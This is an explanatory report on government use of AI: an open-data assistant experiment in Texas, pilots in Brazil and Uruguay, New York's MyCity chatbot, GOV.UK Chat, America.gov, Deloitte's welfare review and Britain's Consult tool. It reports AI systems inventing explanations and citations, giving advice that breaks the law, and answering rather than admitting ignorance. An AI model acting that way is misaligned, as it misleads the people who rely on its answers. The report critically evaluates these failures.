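In a technical check, the assistant answered 15 questions ten times each and was right 80 per cent of the time. Its mistakes included taking a maximum instead of a sum, leaving out a filter and giving millions instead of billions.

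The researchers then randomly assigned 223 Texans to one of four versions of the assistant and asked them to find out which state agency spent the most in 2024, what their own county's three largest spending categories were, and how the state Senate's travel costs had changed. Participants earned an extra dollar for each task they solved.

| Version | People | Fidelity rating (1–7) | Correct answers | Trust in government (1–7) |
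|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue, no explanations | 59 | 4.46 | 51% | 3.68 |
| Catalogue and explanations | 58 | 5.03 | 54% | 3.57 |
| Chat only, no explanations | 51 | 5.39 | 62% | 3.78 |
| Chat only, with explanations | 55 | 5.47 | 62% | 4.10 |

Explanations raised the fidelity ratings (*p* = 0.035), mostly among people who also had the catalogue. Removing the catalogue raised the ratings more (*p* < 0.001), although the researchers had expected the opposite.

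According to the abstract, the reasoning steps also make citizens more effective at finding information. This claim rests on a mediation analysis like the one by Truss and colleagues. Explanations raised the ratings, and people who gave higher ratings had more correct answers. The analysis has the same weakness, since finding an answer easily could itself lead to a high rating. In a direct comparison averaged over both interfaces, people with explanations answered 58 per cent correctly and people without them 56 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

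The experiment provides better evidence for removing the catalogue. People without it answered 62 per cent correctly, against about 52 per cent with it, and judging by the published averages and spreads, the difference is probably not due to chance. Schelhorn and colleagues think the catalogue overloaded people with information. People who clicked more on its tables gave lower ratings (*p* = 0.049), but this analysis covers only 58 people, and those who were already confused may have clicked more.

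The claim that the design increases trust in government is even weaker. People who gave higher fidelity ratings tended to see the government as more transparent, and those who saw it as more transparent tended to trust it more, but these are correlations between questionnaire answers. The differences in trust between the four versions are small enough to be due to chance, and among people with the catalogue, those who saw explanations trusted the government slightly less. Everyone used the portal with an assistant, so the experiment also cannot show that an assistant works better than an ordinary search page.

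### Why people did worse than the assistant

Participants answered 57 per cent of the questions correctly, although the assistant was right 80 per cent of the time in the technical check. Schelhorn and colleagues attribute the gap to participants asking the assistant imprecise questions. This is plausible, because another language model wrote the questions for the technical check, probably with more careful wording than most people would use.

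Some participants may also have copied wrong answers from the assistant. The researchers acknowledge that the explanations may only have reassured people, and call for a study of what people do when the assistant is wrong. If they kept the conversations, they could start by comparing each submitted answer with what the assistant had told that person. This would show which participants copied a wrong figure without noticing the error, and which had a problem with the question and never received a usable figure.

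Schelhorn and colleagues derive two design principles from the experiment. The first, transparent reasoning, is to explain in plain language the steps behind every answer. The second, interface simplification, is to make the chat the default and hide the raw tables. They admit that hiding the tables may make answers harder to verify directly, but do not resolve the conflict. The conflict is serious for Leila, because she may need the table to notice that the explanation beside her answer doesn't help.

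### Pilots in Brazil and Uruguay

The Open Knowledge Foundation is more sceptical about showing the assistant's reasoning. In *IA Trazable para datos públicos*, a presentation to a United Nations data centre in Brazil, Del Boca and Vázquez (2026) object that showing it only passes the job of checking to the citizen, and that the reasoning can change when someone asks the same question again. This is fair criticism of a language model's account of why it chose a table, but it applies less to a record of the search terms and the query that ran, which is evidence of what the assistant did.

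Before its pilots reported any results, the Open Knowledge Foundation also warned that language models rarely answer "I don't know" and tend to overuse their tools to produce an answer. It put the accuracy of database queries at around 50 per cent for commercial models and up to 80 per cent for optimised systems. The Zurich results are much better, but they come from clear questions and datasets that the researchers supplied.

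In its 2026 pilots, the foundation gives the language model a set of prepared tools instead of letting it query the data freely. The model reaches these tools through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to outside data. The Brazilian pilot, with the Office of the Comptroller General, covers parliamentary amendments, through which members of Congress direct public money. The Uruguayan pilot, with the government's digital agency, covers the national energy balance. The governments supplied questions people often ask about these datasets, so the tests reflect real demand better than the Zurich questions do.

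The Open Knowledge Foundation reported in June 2026 that connecting the model to the data was easier than giving it the context to interpret the data. Someone had to explain what each field meant, for instance whether energy "imports" included transit and re-exports, and whether the figures were provisional. When such context was missing, the model tended to supply its own. In the Uruguayan pilot, it attributed a change in the energy figures partly to "climate factors", although the dataset contained no climate data.

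A rule like Zurich's, which stops the assistant when it finds no suitable dataset, would not have prevented this, because the dataset did show that the figures had changed. It did not explain why, and an accurate link to it would have made the invented reason look better supported than it was. The foundation warns more generally that a system can cite the right dataset and still misunderstand a unit or draw an unsupported conclusion.

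People who knew the data had to catch such errors during development, and Del Boca and Vázquez report that this took time and was not always easy. But when experts could not get an answer, they often realised that the government had not published the necessary data, which gave them a reason to make it public.

The foundation announced the prototype's public launch in September 2026 but gave no error rates or user-test results, so its account shows what kinds of mistakes occur but not how often. In the United States, Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues (2026), in *USDC Fellows publish report on using AI to access federal open data*, report that servers of this kind improved the accuracy of data retrieval by 95 per cent. That figure is not much more helpful, because it could mean a rise from 40 to 78 per cent, which would still leave more than one in five results wrong.

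### The right table and the wrong unit

Suppose Leila's assistant finds the correct table, "Payments to suppliers 2025". Its "amount" column lists quarterly payments to consultants of 2,900, 3,100, 2,800 and 3,600. The assistant adds them up correctly and writes, "The city spent £12,400 on outside consultants in 2025", with a link to the table. But the amounts are in thousands of pounds, so the city spent £12.4 million. Leila, who had suspected that the city was overusing consultants, drops the matter.

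Whether she could have noticed depends on what the assistant displayed:

| Evidence beside the answer | Would it reveal the error? |
|---|---|
| Link to the table | No, the table is the right one, unless she opens it and finds the unit |
| "I selected payments to consultants and added the four quarters" | No, this is an accurate description of the steps |
| The database query | No, the query is correct |
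| The four payments and their total | No, if the column heading is only "amount" |
| The column's definition, "amounts in thousands of pounds" | Yes, if she sees it next to the figure |
| The city's total spending, with the same mistake: "£2.1 million" | Probably, since a city could hardly run on so little |

The assistant made its mistake only when it wrote the sentence, so evidence about the earlier steps cannot reveal it. Such evidence might even reassure Leila, because everything she checks is correct. In the Texas prototype, the unit would probably appear in the dataset's description in the catalogue, the part that Schelhorn and colleagues recommend hiding by default. An assistant could keep the catalogue hidden and still show the four rows it used, with the column's definition above them. Leila could then check the unit in seconds, and if Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, people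 are more likely to check when it takes so little effort.

Rerunning the code would not help either, because it would return 12,400 every time. In *Is traceability enough when AI answers questions about open data?*, a discussion Kannika started on the Open Knowledge Foundation's forum, a contributor describes a tool that answers each question with a notebook. A notebook is a document that combines code and its results so that others can rerun the code. The contributor notes that an outside service can certify that an answer is reproducible, but not that it is correct. A second language model therefore reviews each draft, and staff can correct it before they approve it. The developers have kept the tool internal for now so that it does not give the public wrong answers.

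In the same discussion, a member of Open Knowledge Nepal, which runs a similar assistant, calls traceability necessary but not sufficient for trust. Most of the assistant's users are not data specialists, and they come to trust it as they become familiar with it and repeatedly get accurate answers. This trust is reasonable if errors are rare, but people may have stopped checking by the time one occurs.

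The city could prevent Leila's error by storing the unit with the column in machine-readable form. Ordinary code would then turn 12,400 into "£12.4 million" and insert it into the answer, so the language model would never have to interpret the number. This would not stop the model from adding that spending rose "because of several large IT projects", so someone who knows the data would still have to test the assistant.

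## Government chatbots in New York and the United Kingdom

New York City and the British government have both offered the public a chatbot that explains rules. People may act on its answers, so a wrong one can lead them to break the law or miss money they are entitled to. New York took its chatbot offline in February 2026, a little over two years after launch. Britain opened GOV.UK Chat to all users of a government app the following month.

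### MyCity, from launch to closure

Mayor Eric Adams announced New York's chatbot in October 2023 as part of MyCity, an overhaul of the city's digital services. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and answered business owners' questions about city rules. According to THE CITY's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), the city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages".

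In March 2024 the non-profit news outlet The Markup tested that promise by asking the chatbot questions. Its article *NYC’s AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) reported several answers that would have led people to act illegally. The table compares three of these answers with the law, using details from Quartz and from TechRadar's *A New York business chatbot is sending out some particularly bad information*.

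| Subject | The chatbot's answer | The rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants on rental assistance | Landlords do not have to accept them | Discrimination based on a lawful source of income, including assistance, has been illegal since 2008, with some exceptions |
| Cash | A business may refuse it | A city law of 2020 bans cashless businesses |
| Tips | An employer may take a share of workers' tips | The law forbids this |

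The correct rule on rental assistance was on the city's own website. The chatbot either had no access to that page, failed to find it or misread it.

Business owners were unlikely to notice these errors because they were asking about rules they did not know. A landlord who wanted to turn away tenants on assistance also had little reason to question an answer that suited him. The tenants and workers, who stood to lose most, never saw the conversations. The journalists found the errors because they looked up the law and had no stake in the answer.

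Adams acknowledged that the chatbot had problems but said it needed real-world use to improve, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). The city kept it online and told users not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice. Julia Stoyanovich, a professor at New York University, called this approach "reckless and irresponsible", according to NYU's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*. The disclaimer undermined the chatbot's purpose. A shopkeeper who asks whether she may refuse cash is asking about the law, so if she follows the disclaimer she has to find the answer elsewhere.

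The city later corrected some answers and seemed to narrow the questions the chatbot would answer. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, who faced a $12 billion budget gap, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) notes that building its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000 and that the running costs were unclear. By 4 February the city had taken the chatbot down and posted a notice that its "beta test has ended".

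The Markup mentions no audit of the chatbot. A member of Mamdani's transition team had read the press reports and suggested closing the chatbot as a possible way to save money. The errors therefore contributed to the closure, but only 22 months after journalists first reported them, and only once the city needed money.

### How GOV.UK Chat writes an answer

The Government Digital Service, which runs the British government's website GOV.UK, built its first prototype in July 2023. GOV.UK Chat uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means that software first finds relevant official text and a language model then writes an answer from it. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes the main parts. If Irene asked how to get an advance on her first benefit payment, they would work roughly like this:

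1. A filter blocks harmful or inappropriate questions.
2. A language model classifies her question and picks a type of response from a fixed set. It might ask her to clarify the question or search for guidance.
3. The software searches GOV.UK by meaning, as Zurich's data assistant does, and retrieves sections of pages.
4. It reorders the results to favour the kinds of document most likely to be current and relevant.
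5. Anthropic's Claude writes an answer from those sections and cites them.
6. A second filter checks the answer before Irene sees it.

The software stores pages in sections because the first version could not answer some questions when the page was too long. Each section keeps the headings above it. For example, the sentence "You must apply within three months" might appear under the heading "If you adopt a child". Without the heading, the language model could give that deadline to every parent.

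The developers instruct Claude to use only the guidance it receives. If GOV.UK does not fully answer the question, Claude gives a partial answer and points to the closest guidance. Such instructions reduce made-up information but cannot rule it out, and the Government Digital Service acknowledges that no such system is foolproof.

### What the pilots measured

The service ran three pilots before it released the chatbot to all users of the app. The first used OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The second began in November 2024, used GPT-4o and was aimed at people who run a business. The figures come from the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) and *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

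| Test | People | Questions | Found it useful | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private pilot, late 2023 | 1,000 invited | Not given | Nearly 70% | Just under 65% |
| Web pilot, from November 2024 | 10,136 | 23,838 | Not given | Not given |
| App pilot, 2025 | 641 | 2,670 | 73% | 64% |
| First seven weeks in the app, 2026 | Over 7,800 | Over 15,000 | Not given | Not given |

The pilots were large, but the satisfaction scores come from few people. In the first pilot, 157 people answered the survey. The app percentages correspond to 33 and 29 of the 45 people whose responses the team analysed, so each could easily be off by 13 or 14 percentage points. The 576 surveys the team analysed from the web pilot would give much more precise usefulness and satisfaction scores, but the team's summary of the pilots does not include them.

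Subject experts and automated tools rate accuracy separately, and count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published GOV.UK content. The accuracy score rose from 76 per cent in the earliest benchmark to 90 per cent in the figure published in March 2026. The Government Digital Service says GOV.UK Chat scores higher than popular commercial assistants on questions about government, but gives no figures for the comparison.

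In the first pilot, experts found a few cases in which the chatbot presented false information as fact, mostly after ambiguous or inappropriate questions. By 2026, a typical inaccurate answer covered some parts of a question and missed others. If GOV.UK Chat correctly told Irene how to ask for an advance but left out the deadline, she could lose the money even though everything in the answer was true.

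The chatbot also responds to only 88 per cent of the questions within its scope. If the 90 per cent accuracy applies to those it answers, then of every 100 questions within its scope, about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get a faulty one and 12 get none. At that rate, it would have given about 1,300 faulty answers in the first seven weeks, even if every question was within scope.

### Better answers and the same satisfaction

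Measured accuracy rose by 14 points, while satisfaction stayed at about 65 per cent. The comparison is rough because the surveys were small, the users differed, and the 76 per cent accuracy figure may not come from the version of the chatbot used in the first survey. Still, a manager who tracked only satisfaction would have missed the improvement in accuracy, and would probably miss a decline.

Satisfaction also depends on speed. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, and people in a test were more satisfied when the team simulated faster responses. An agency trying to raise its satisfaction score could therefore be tempted to switch to a faster but less accurate model. The Government Digital Service says it puts accuracy first.

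Even the accuracy score measures only the chatbot's answers, not whether users end up with the right idea. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reports a medical experiment in which Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public ten clinical scenarios. The language models on their own identified relevant conditions in 94.9 per cent of cases, but people who used them did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than people who used their usual sources. In the Texas experiment with open data, participants also answered fewer questions correctly than the assistant had in its technical check.

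The questions people ask GOV.UK are often simpler than a diagnosis, so the loss may be smaller. The team could measure it. Its web pilot included 99 usability tests with five timed tasks each, or nearly 500 attempts. The summary of the pilots does not report what share of attempts ended with the right answer, which would be more informative than the satisfaction score. The service also told a reader in 2024 that it had not compared the chatbot with search because its existing measures were unsuitable. Users say the chatbot saves them time, which is plausible, but there is no comparison to confirm it.

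### Do people check an official answer?

The most important finding of the first British pilot was that some users underestimated or dismissed the risk of errors because they associated GOV.UK with credibility and a duty of care. Decades of reliable leaflets and web pages may have given them good reason to trust the government's information, but people can extend that trust to a chatbot that is less reliable.

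Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies for evidence about "organization-backed AI advisors", chatbots whose answers people reasonably take as coming from the organisation that offers them. They ran no experiment of their own. They distinguish between whether people suspect that an answer may be wrong, whether they check it, and whether they act on it, which other researchers often don't separate. Checking requires both opening the right page and noticing the error, and a person who opens the page may still miss the error.

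All 18 studies examined whether people relied on the AI, but the review classified only six as examining whether people checked its answers and two as examining suspicion. Most of the 18 took place outside official channels, in settings such as quizzes, shopping and simulated advice. The review therefore doesn't show how often people check an answer that carries a government's name, or whether the name makes them check less. For that reason the observation from the British pilot is still useful, although the service did not publish how many users it applied to.

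The review has more to offer on what encourages checking:

- General warnings do little. In one trial, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used the chatbot's diagnostic advice.
- Links to sources look better. In a large experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations alone made people rely more on right and wrong answers alike, whereas sources reduced reliance on wrong ones.
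- Descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people detect its errors in three different kinds of task, though few studies have tested this.

New York relied mainly on the first of these, though it also told people to check the links. GOV.UK Chat has a general warning on its opening screens. It also links to the source guidance with every answer, according to the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026). Research participants said they valued being able to check answers at the source, but the service has not published how often they did so. Data on how many people open the links would be easy to collect and more informative than another survey.

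A link also helps less with an incomplete answer than with a false one. To find a missing deadline, Irene would have to read the page herself, which is the work the chatbot was supposed to save her. The problem grows as the service takes on broader questions. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) describes a new parent who asks what help is available and gets one answer drawn from three departments. That would be convenient, but checking it could mean reading three sets of guidance. Fewer people would check it if Vasconcelos and colleagues are right that the effort involved puts people off.

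The third finding suggests an inexpensive improvement. Because answers often leave something out, the service could replace "AI can make mistakes" with a warning that the answer may omit conditions or deadlines, next to a link to the section that lists them. Nobody has yet shown that this would work on GOV.UK.

A warning may not protect the organisation either. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. New York's chatbot made the same kind of error about rental assistance.

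### When the official page is out of date

GOV.UK Chat's evaluators check facts against GOV.UK, so the accuracy score is reliable only if GOV.UK is right. America.gov, a newer American chatbot, shows what can happen when government sources are wrong. The White House launched it on 29 September 2026 with a promise of answers "only from official government sources", and a reporter sent it 37 health questions for CBS News' *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*.

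She asked in three different ways whether newborns should get a hepatitis B vaccination. In December 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, had dropped its recommendation to vaccinate every newborn. In March 2026 a judge paused that change, which restored the recommendation. America.gov followed the official page from December, because it favours the most recent official source, and never mentioned the court order. An evaluator or user who checked the answer against that page would have found that the two matched, and so would have missed the error.

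Official pages contradict each other on vaccines and autism. The chatbot quoted both versions and flagged the contradiction, which is more useful to a citizen than a confident summary of one version.

A government also decides which topics its chatbot will not discuss. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that America.gov at first contradicted some of President Trump's false claims, including one about the 2020 election, and then stopped answering certain political questions. The change led to speculation that the administration had interfered. A public log of changes to the chatbot's instructions would let outsiders see who altered what. Without one, they can only keep asking the same questions and see whether the answers change.

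### The rule and the decision

Suppose Irene asks GOV.UK Chat why the agency is holding back her advance. At best it can tell her how advances work, who can get one and where to complain. It has no access to her file, so it cannot tell her that a model scored her request at 65 or that her bank account counted against her. The 90 per cent accuracy figure is therefore no evidence about explanations of individual decisions.

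A general answer could mislead her. If the guidance lists three common reasons for a delay, she may assume one of them applies to her and send the wrong documents. Some users in the pilots wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal information. The service does not offer this yet, but its team hopes to let the chatbot hand people over to the right department.

MyCity also answered from public web pages, and America.gov so far only sorts through public information. Engadget's *There's now an official US government AI chatbot* reports plans for America.gov to handle tasks such as passport applications from next year. There seems to be no documented case of a government chatbot telling a person why an official made a particular decision in their case.

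Governments do use language models on individual cases, but to help officials. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* describes two Home Office tools, one that summarises asylum seekers' cases and one that searches policy documents. The campaign group reports that claimants do not learn when officials use AI to summarise their cases, and that experts checked only 0.3 per cent of the summaries generated between April and July. Claimants therefore have little chance to correct a wrong date or add a missing event.

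### Faster access, and who listens

The case for GOV.UK Chat is strong if people would otherwise have to search 80,000 pages of guidance or wait on the phone. It works at any hour, people can use ordinary words instead of official terms, and some users said it had saved them a call. A language model can in principle also answer in other languages, which could help people who struggle with official English. However, the service's summary of its pilots includes no results on this.

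People also ask commercial chatbots about government rules, whether or not an official one exists. Rees reports in *UK tax authority plans digital ambassadors to counter AI misinformation* that HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, traced wrong advice about VAT deadlines to a single website. Other sites copied the error, and AI tools then repeated it. Taxpayers who followed the advice could have missed a deadline and paid a penalty. An official chatbot that is wrong one time in ten may still be an improvement on that, but HMRC has responded by making its guidance easier for other companies' models to find.

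In August 2026, GOV.UK Chat was available only in the GOV.UK app, and the Government Digital Service still described it as experimental. Tests on the website were planned for later that year. Users need a GOV.UK One Login account and a fairly recent smartphone. People without these can still use the website and helplines. Computer Weekly notes that the government also acknowledges problems with the app's usability in its accessibility statement.

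Eric Gordon objects that better access does not by itself create trust. In *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust* (Gordon, 2026), he argues that governments already collect far more public comments than they act on, and that a chatbot gives them another channel for talking to the public rather than listening to it. His main example of a different approach is Evanston, Illinois. In 2022 the city learned that life expectancy in its Fifth Ward, a mostly Black neighbourhood, was 16 years below the city average. Before publishing the data, it invited residents to examine them, add what they knew and discuss the consequences. Gordon reports that residents were then willing to work with the city on the problem.

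One success story cannot show that listening causes trust, and residents' meetings would not give a shopkeeper an immediate answer about whether she may refuse cash. But a chatbot also receives thousands of questions, which show where people find the rules confusing or unfair. The Government Digital Service already studies its conversation logs to improve the answers. It could also publish the questions that official guidance failed to answer, with personal details removed. If hundreds of people asked why their advance was on hold, MPs would have a reason to ask the department the same question.

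## AI-assisted reports: a welfare review in Australia and consultation summaries in Britain

An error in an official report can do wider harm than a chatbot's wrong answer to one person, because it can affect a policy for thousands. In 2025, after the Australian government published an AI-assisted report on welfare penalties, a university researcher found false references in it. In Britain, officials have compared Consult, an AI tool that sorts responses to public consultations, with the judgement of human reviewers.

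### A review of Australia's welfare penalties

Many Australian job-seekers have to complete set tasks to receive income support, and a system called the Targeted Compliance Framework penalises those who don't. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to check whether the system worked as intended. Austaxpolicy's *Final report targeted compliance framework assurance review* says a central question was whether reviewers could trace the rules in the computer code back to law and policy. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025 for a fee of A$440,000. According to Brookes, in *Australia's automated compliance tech a global outlier*, the report described the system as almost entirely automated and unusual by international standards.

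Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited a book by his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford that he had never heard of. He says in Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors* that the book was either an AI invention or "the world's best kept secret". He found up to 20 errors and alerted the media. In August, a journalist sent the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a list of false references, which the department later released with other letters and emails under freedom of information law. The table shows four of the errors.

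| In the report | What was wrong | How a reader could find out |
|---|---|---|
| A 2021 book by Burton Crawford on justice in the welfare state, cited on five pages | She never wrote it | Search a library catalogue or ask her |
| A 2012 law journal article by Carolyn Adams | It does not seem to exist | Look up that issue of the journal |
| An article by Terry Carney, cited in support of design principles for the IT system | The title was wrong, and the real article argues against excessive conditions on welfare | Read the article |
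| A quotation from a federal judge | The judge never said it | Read the judgment |

Rudge considered the invented quotation the most serious error, because the report was in effect an audit of whether the department obeyed the law. The court case concerned Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that had demanded money from welfare recipients.

Only a specialist was likely to notice that a book title looked odd, but anyone with a library catalogue could have confirmed that the book did not exist. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had a chance to do this before publication. On 1 July it emailed Deloitte about broken links in the footnotes, which it listed as formatting issues. Links break for many innocent reasons, but a search for the sources themselves might have exposed the problem.

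### What Deloitte disclosed

On 2 September Deloitte told Australia's Department of Finance that its staff had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI tools to analyse code. In a letter of 8 September, the employment department complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI had caused the false references, and demanded that Deloitte repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22 per cent of the fee. Deloitte agreed, but Greens senator Barbara Pocock thought it should refund the whole fee.

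A corrected report appeared on 3 October. Its methods section now discloses that Deloitte used a tool built on GPT-4o, which the department had licensed and hosted, to address "traceability and documentation gaps" (quoted in RealKM's *Deloitte AI report*, 2025). The department had agreed to this technical use. Deloitte's letter listing the changes does not mention disclosing the other two uses, which had probably caused the errors, so a reader of the corrected report could easily blame the GPT-4o tool instead.

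The department's web page, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025), described the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". Deloitte had also rewritten its summary of the court case. In February 2026 the department replaced the report again to make further corrections, according to the current version of the page, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

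### Whether the findings stand

Deloitte and the department both say the corrections did not change the findings or recommendations. That is plausible for the findings about the IT system, which rest on code, internal documents and interviews rather than academic articles, but an outsider would need that material to confirm it. Deloitte calls its check of the report an "Independent Review", but its own chief risk officer directed the check.

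The recommendations on design are harder to defend. If the Carney article does not support them, correcting its title in a footnote does not solve the problem.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman also found serious problems with the penalties. According to APO, a separate investigation concluded that agencies had cancelled people's income support unlawfully. These findings support the claim that the system was faulty, but they do not confirm what Deloitte found in the code.

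Disclosure alone does not prevent such errors. In 2026 Western Australia's government paid Deloitte A$166,000 for a report on merging three universities. According to UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*, the report disclosed that Deloitte had used generative AI to gather research, summarise information and proofread. It still contained invented references and wrong sums. For example, it added $514 million and $145 million to get $399 million instead of $659 million. The addition errors may have nothing to do with AI, but checking the sums in a spreadsheet would have caught them. The state government demanded its money back and suspended the firm from most public contracts for three months, according to Head Topics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*.

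### How Consult sorts responses

The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses. Officials or contractors traditionally read a sample, draw up a list of common arguments, called themes, and then go through every response to record which themes it contains. The Incubator for AI, a government team, built Consult to do most of this work:

1. Consult reads all the answers to a question and proposes a long and a short list of themes.
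2. Officials merge, split, reword or add themes and approve a final list.
3. A language model assigns one or more of these themes to each answer.
4. Officials see on a dashboard how often each theme occurs, and can read the original answers.

The main result is therefore a set of counts, and people still have to decide what these mean for policy.

Suppose a beautician named Morag responds to a consultation on cosmetic treatments such as lip fillers. She writes that clinics should need a licence, but that a high fee would close small businesses. A human reviewer assigns her answer two themes, "licensing" and "cost to small businesses", but Consult assigns it only "licensing".

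To measure how well Consult did, its developers use the F1 score, which combines two figures. Precision is the share of Consult's themes that are correct, here 1 out of 1. Recall is the share of the correct themes that Consult found, here 1 out of 2. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For Morag's answer, this gives 2 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.67. A perfect match scores 1, and an answer scores 0 if Consult finds none of the right themes. The developers average the scores over all answers. They count the reviewer's themes as correct, which they acknowledge is a simplification because people often disagree about themes.

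### Three consultations

*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes the first live test, a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. The consultation drew responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations, according to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*. The table compares this test with two later uses, a review of the water industry and a DWP consultation on reforming disability benefits. The figures for the later two come from the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* and the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025).

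| | Cosmetic procedures | Water industry | Disability benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Over 2,000 responses | Over 50,000 responses | 87,738 answers in the evaluation |
| F1, Consult and reviewers | 0.76 | 0.79 and 0.82 (two groups) | 0.816 |
| F1, between reviewers | 0.81 (from an earlier test) | 0.74 | 0.710 |
| Answers whose themes reviewers left unchanged | 60% | Not given | 73% |
| Median time to check an answer | 23 seconds | Not given | 19 seconds |

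These scores suggest that Consult agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. That would be good enough for many purposes, but the comparison favours Consult. In the Scottish and DWP tests, reviewers saw and corrected Consult's choices of themes instead of assigning themes from scratch. They may therefore have accepted some choices they would not have made themselves, as people did with the model's advice in the loan experiment.

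Two people who edit the same draft can also easily agree with each other less than with the draft. Suppose Consult gets six of ten answers wrong, and one reviewer corrects three of them while a second corrects the other three. Each reviewer agrees with Consult on seven answers, but the reviewers agree with each other on only four. Consult would seem more reliable than the reviewers even though it got most of the answers wrong.

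The two DWP scores also come from different phases of the test, and officials gave feedback on the themes in between. DWP separately tested Consult on responses to a campaign website, which included questions such as how losing a disability benefit would affect people's lives. In the first phase, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against two groups of reviewers, slightly below the 0.48 the groups scored against each other. In the second phase, it scored 0.86 against single reviewers. The score could have risen because the themes were better or because reviewers accepted more of the themes Consult assigned. A fairer test would have some reviewers assign themes without seeing Consult's.

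In its press release on the water review, the government said that Consult agreed with "one or both" groups of experts almost 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55 per cent of the time. Counting agreement with either group gives Consult two chances to match. If it had an independent 60 per cent chance of agreeing with each group, it would agree with at least one of them 84 per cent of the time.

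### How much time it saves

Consult sorted the water responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The checking averaged less than two seconds per response, so the experts cannot have read them all. The Independent Water Commission's *Interim summary of responses* confirms that the comparison with human reviewers used a sample. The commission's team also read responses from "stakeholders" in detail, so an ordinary customer with an unusual argument depended more on Consult than an organisation did.

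The UK government projects that Consult will save 75,000 days of work a year, worth £20 million. In Scotland, where officials checked every response, they felt that Consult had saved them a lot of time, but the evaluation does not compare the total time with that of a conventional analysis. Approving the themes was also so demanding that Makinson and colleagues call the process unsustainable for future consultations. The savings will depend on how much checking officials give up. The government said in *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* that it would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials reviewing every response.

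### How an average hides a small group

Suppose 1,000 people respond to Morag's consultation. Forty live on islands and argue that a rule requiring a nurse on the premises would end treatments there. The list of themes includes this argument, but Consult misses it every time and files the 40 answers under "general opposition". They score 0. If the other 960 answers average 0.80, the overall score is:

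(960 × 0.80 + 40 × 0) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.77

The islanders' argument is gone, but the score has fallen by only 0.03 and is still higher than the score in the Scottish test, which the government described as good. Recall for that theme would reveal the problem, because it would be 0 out of 40.

Makinson and colleagues publish enough figures on one of the six Scottish questions to calculate recall for each theme. Reviewers assigned the three most common themes 721 times, and Consult had found the theme in 83 per cent of those cases. For the other seven themes, which reviewers assigned 307 times, the figure was 69 per cent. For the rarest theme, it was five out of ten. Consult missed the less common arguments more often, though this is only one question.

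The evaluators' other main test, which compares the order of the themes by frequency, would not have shown this, because the rarest theme was last on both Consult's list and the reviewers'. On this question, Consult and the reviewers disagreed about which theme was the most common. On four of the six questions, one theme's rank differed by four or five places between the two lists. Makinson and colleagues still conclude that the differences in ranking were negligible.

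In the DWP evaluation, the ranking test left out every theme that made up less than 5 per cent of the answers to a question. With 5,000 answers, it would leave out an argument that 249 people made. A few answers can move a rare theme by several places, which is a reason for the rule, but the rule also means the test can't show how Consult treats small groups.

Arguments can also be lost before Consult assigns any themes, if the list of themes leaves them out. In Scotland, reviewers used the label "other" 793 times and Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added this label, they removed Consult's label saying that the person had given no reason. Some of the 793 uses were reviewers' mistakes or a way to mark negative answers, but others marked real arguments missing from the list. The reviewers later realised that most of these arguments had been on Consult's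 original long list and were lost when it was shortened, and felt that they should have trusted it more.

DWP's reviewers marked about 3,200 answers (4.5 per cent) "none of the above". According to the evaluation, this suggests that the list covered all the common themes. It probably did, but someone would have to read those answers to find out whether they included a less common but important argument.

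### Whether all groups get an equal hearing

DWP's evaluation tested for bias against disabled people. Consult scored 0.819 on answers from people who said they had a disability or health condition and 0.815 on answers from those who said they did not. Reviewers marked "none of the above" 4.4 per cent of the time for both groups. This is good evidence that Consult did not treat disabled people as a whole worse in this consultation. However, the width of the published confidence intervals implies that disabled people wrote about five times as many of these answers as non-disabled people, so the test does not show how Consult treats a minority, such as deaf people among disabled people.

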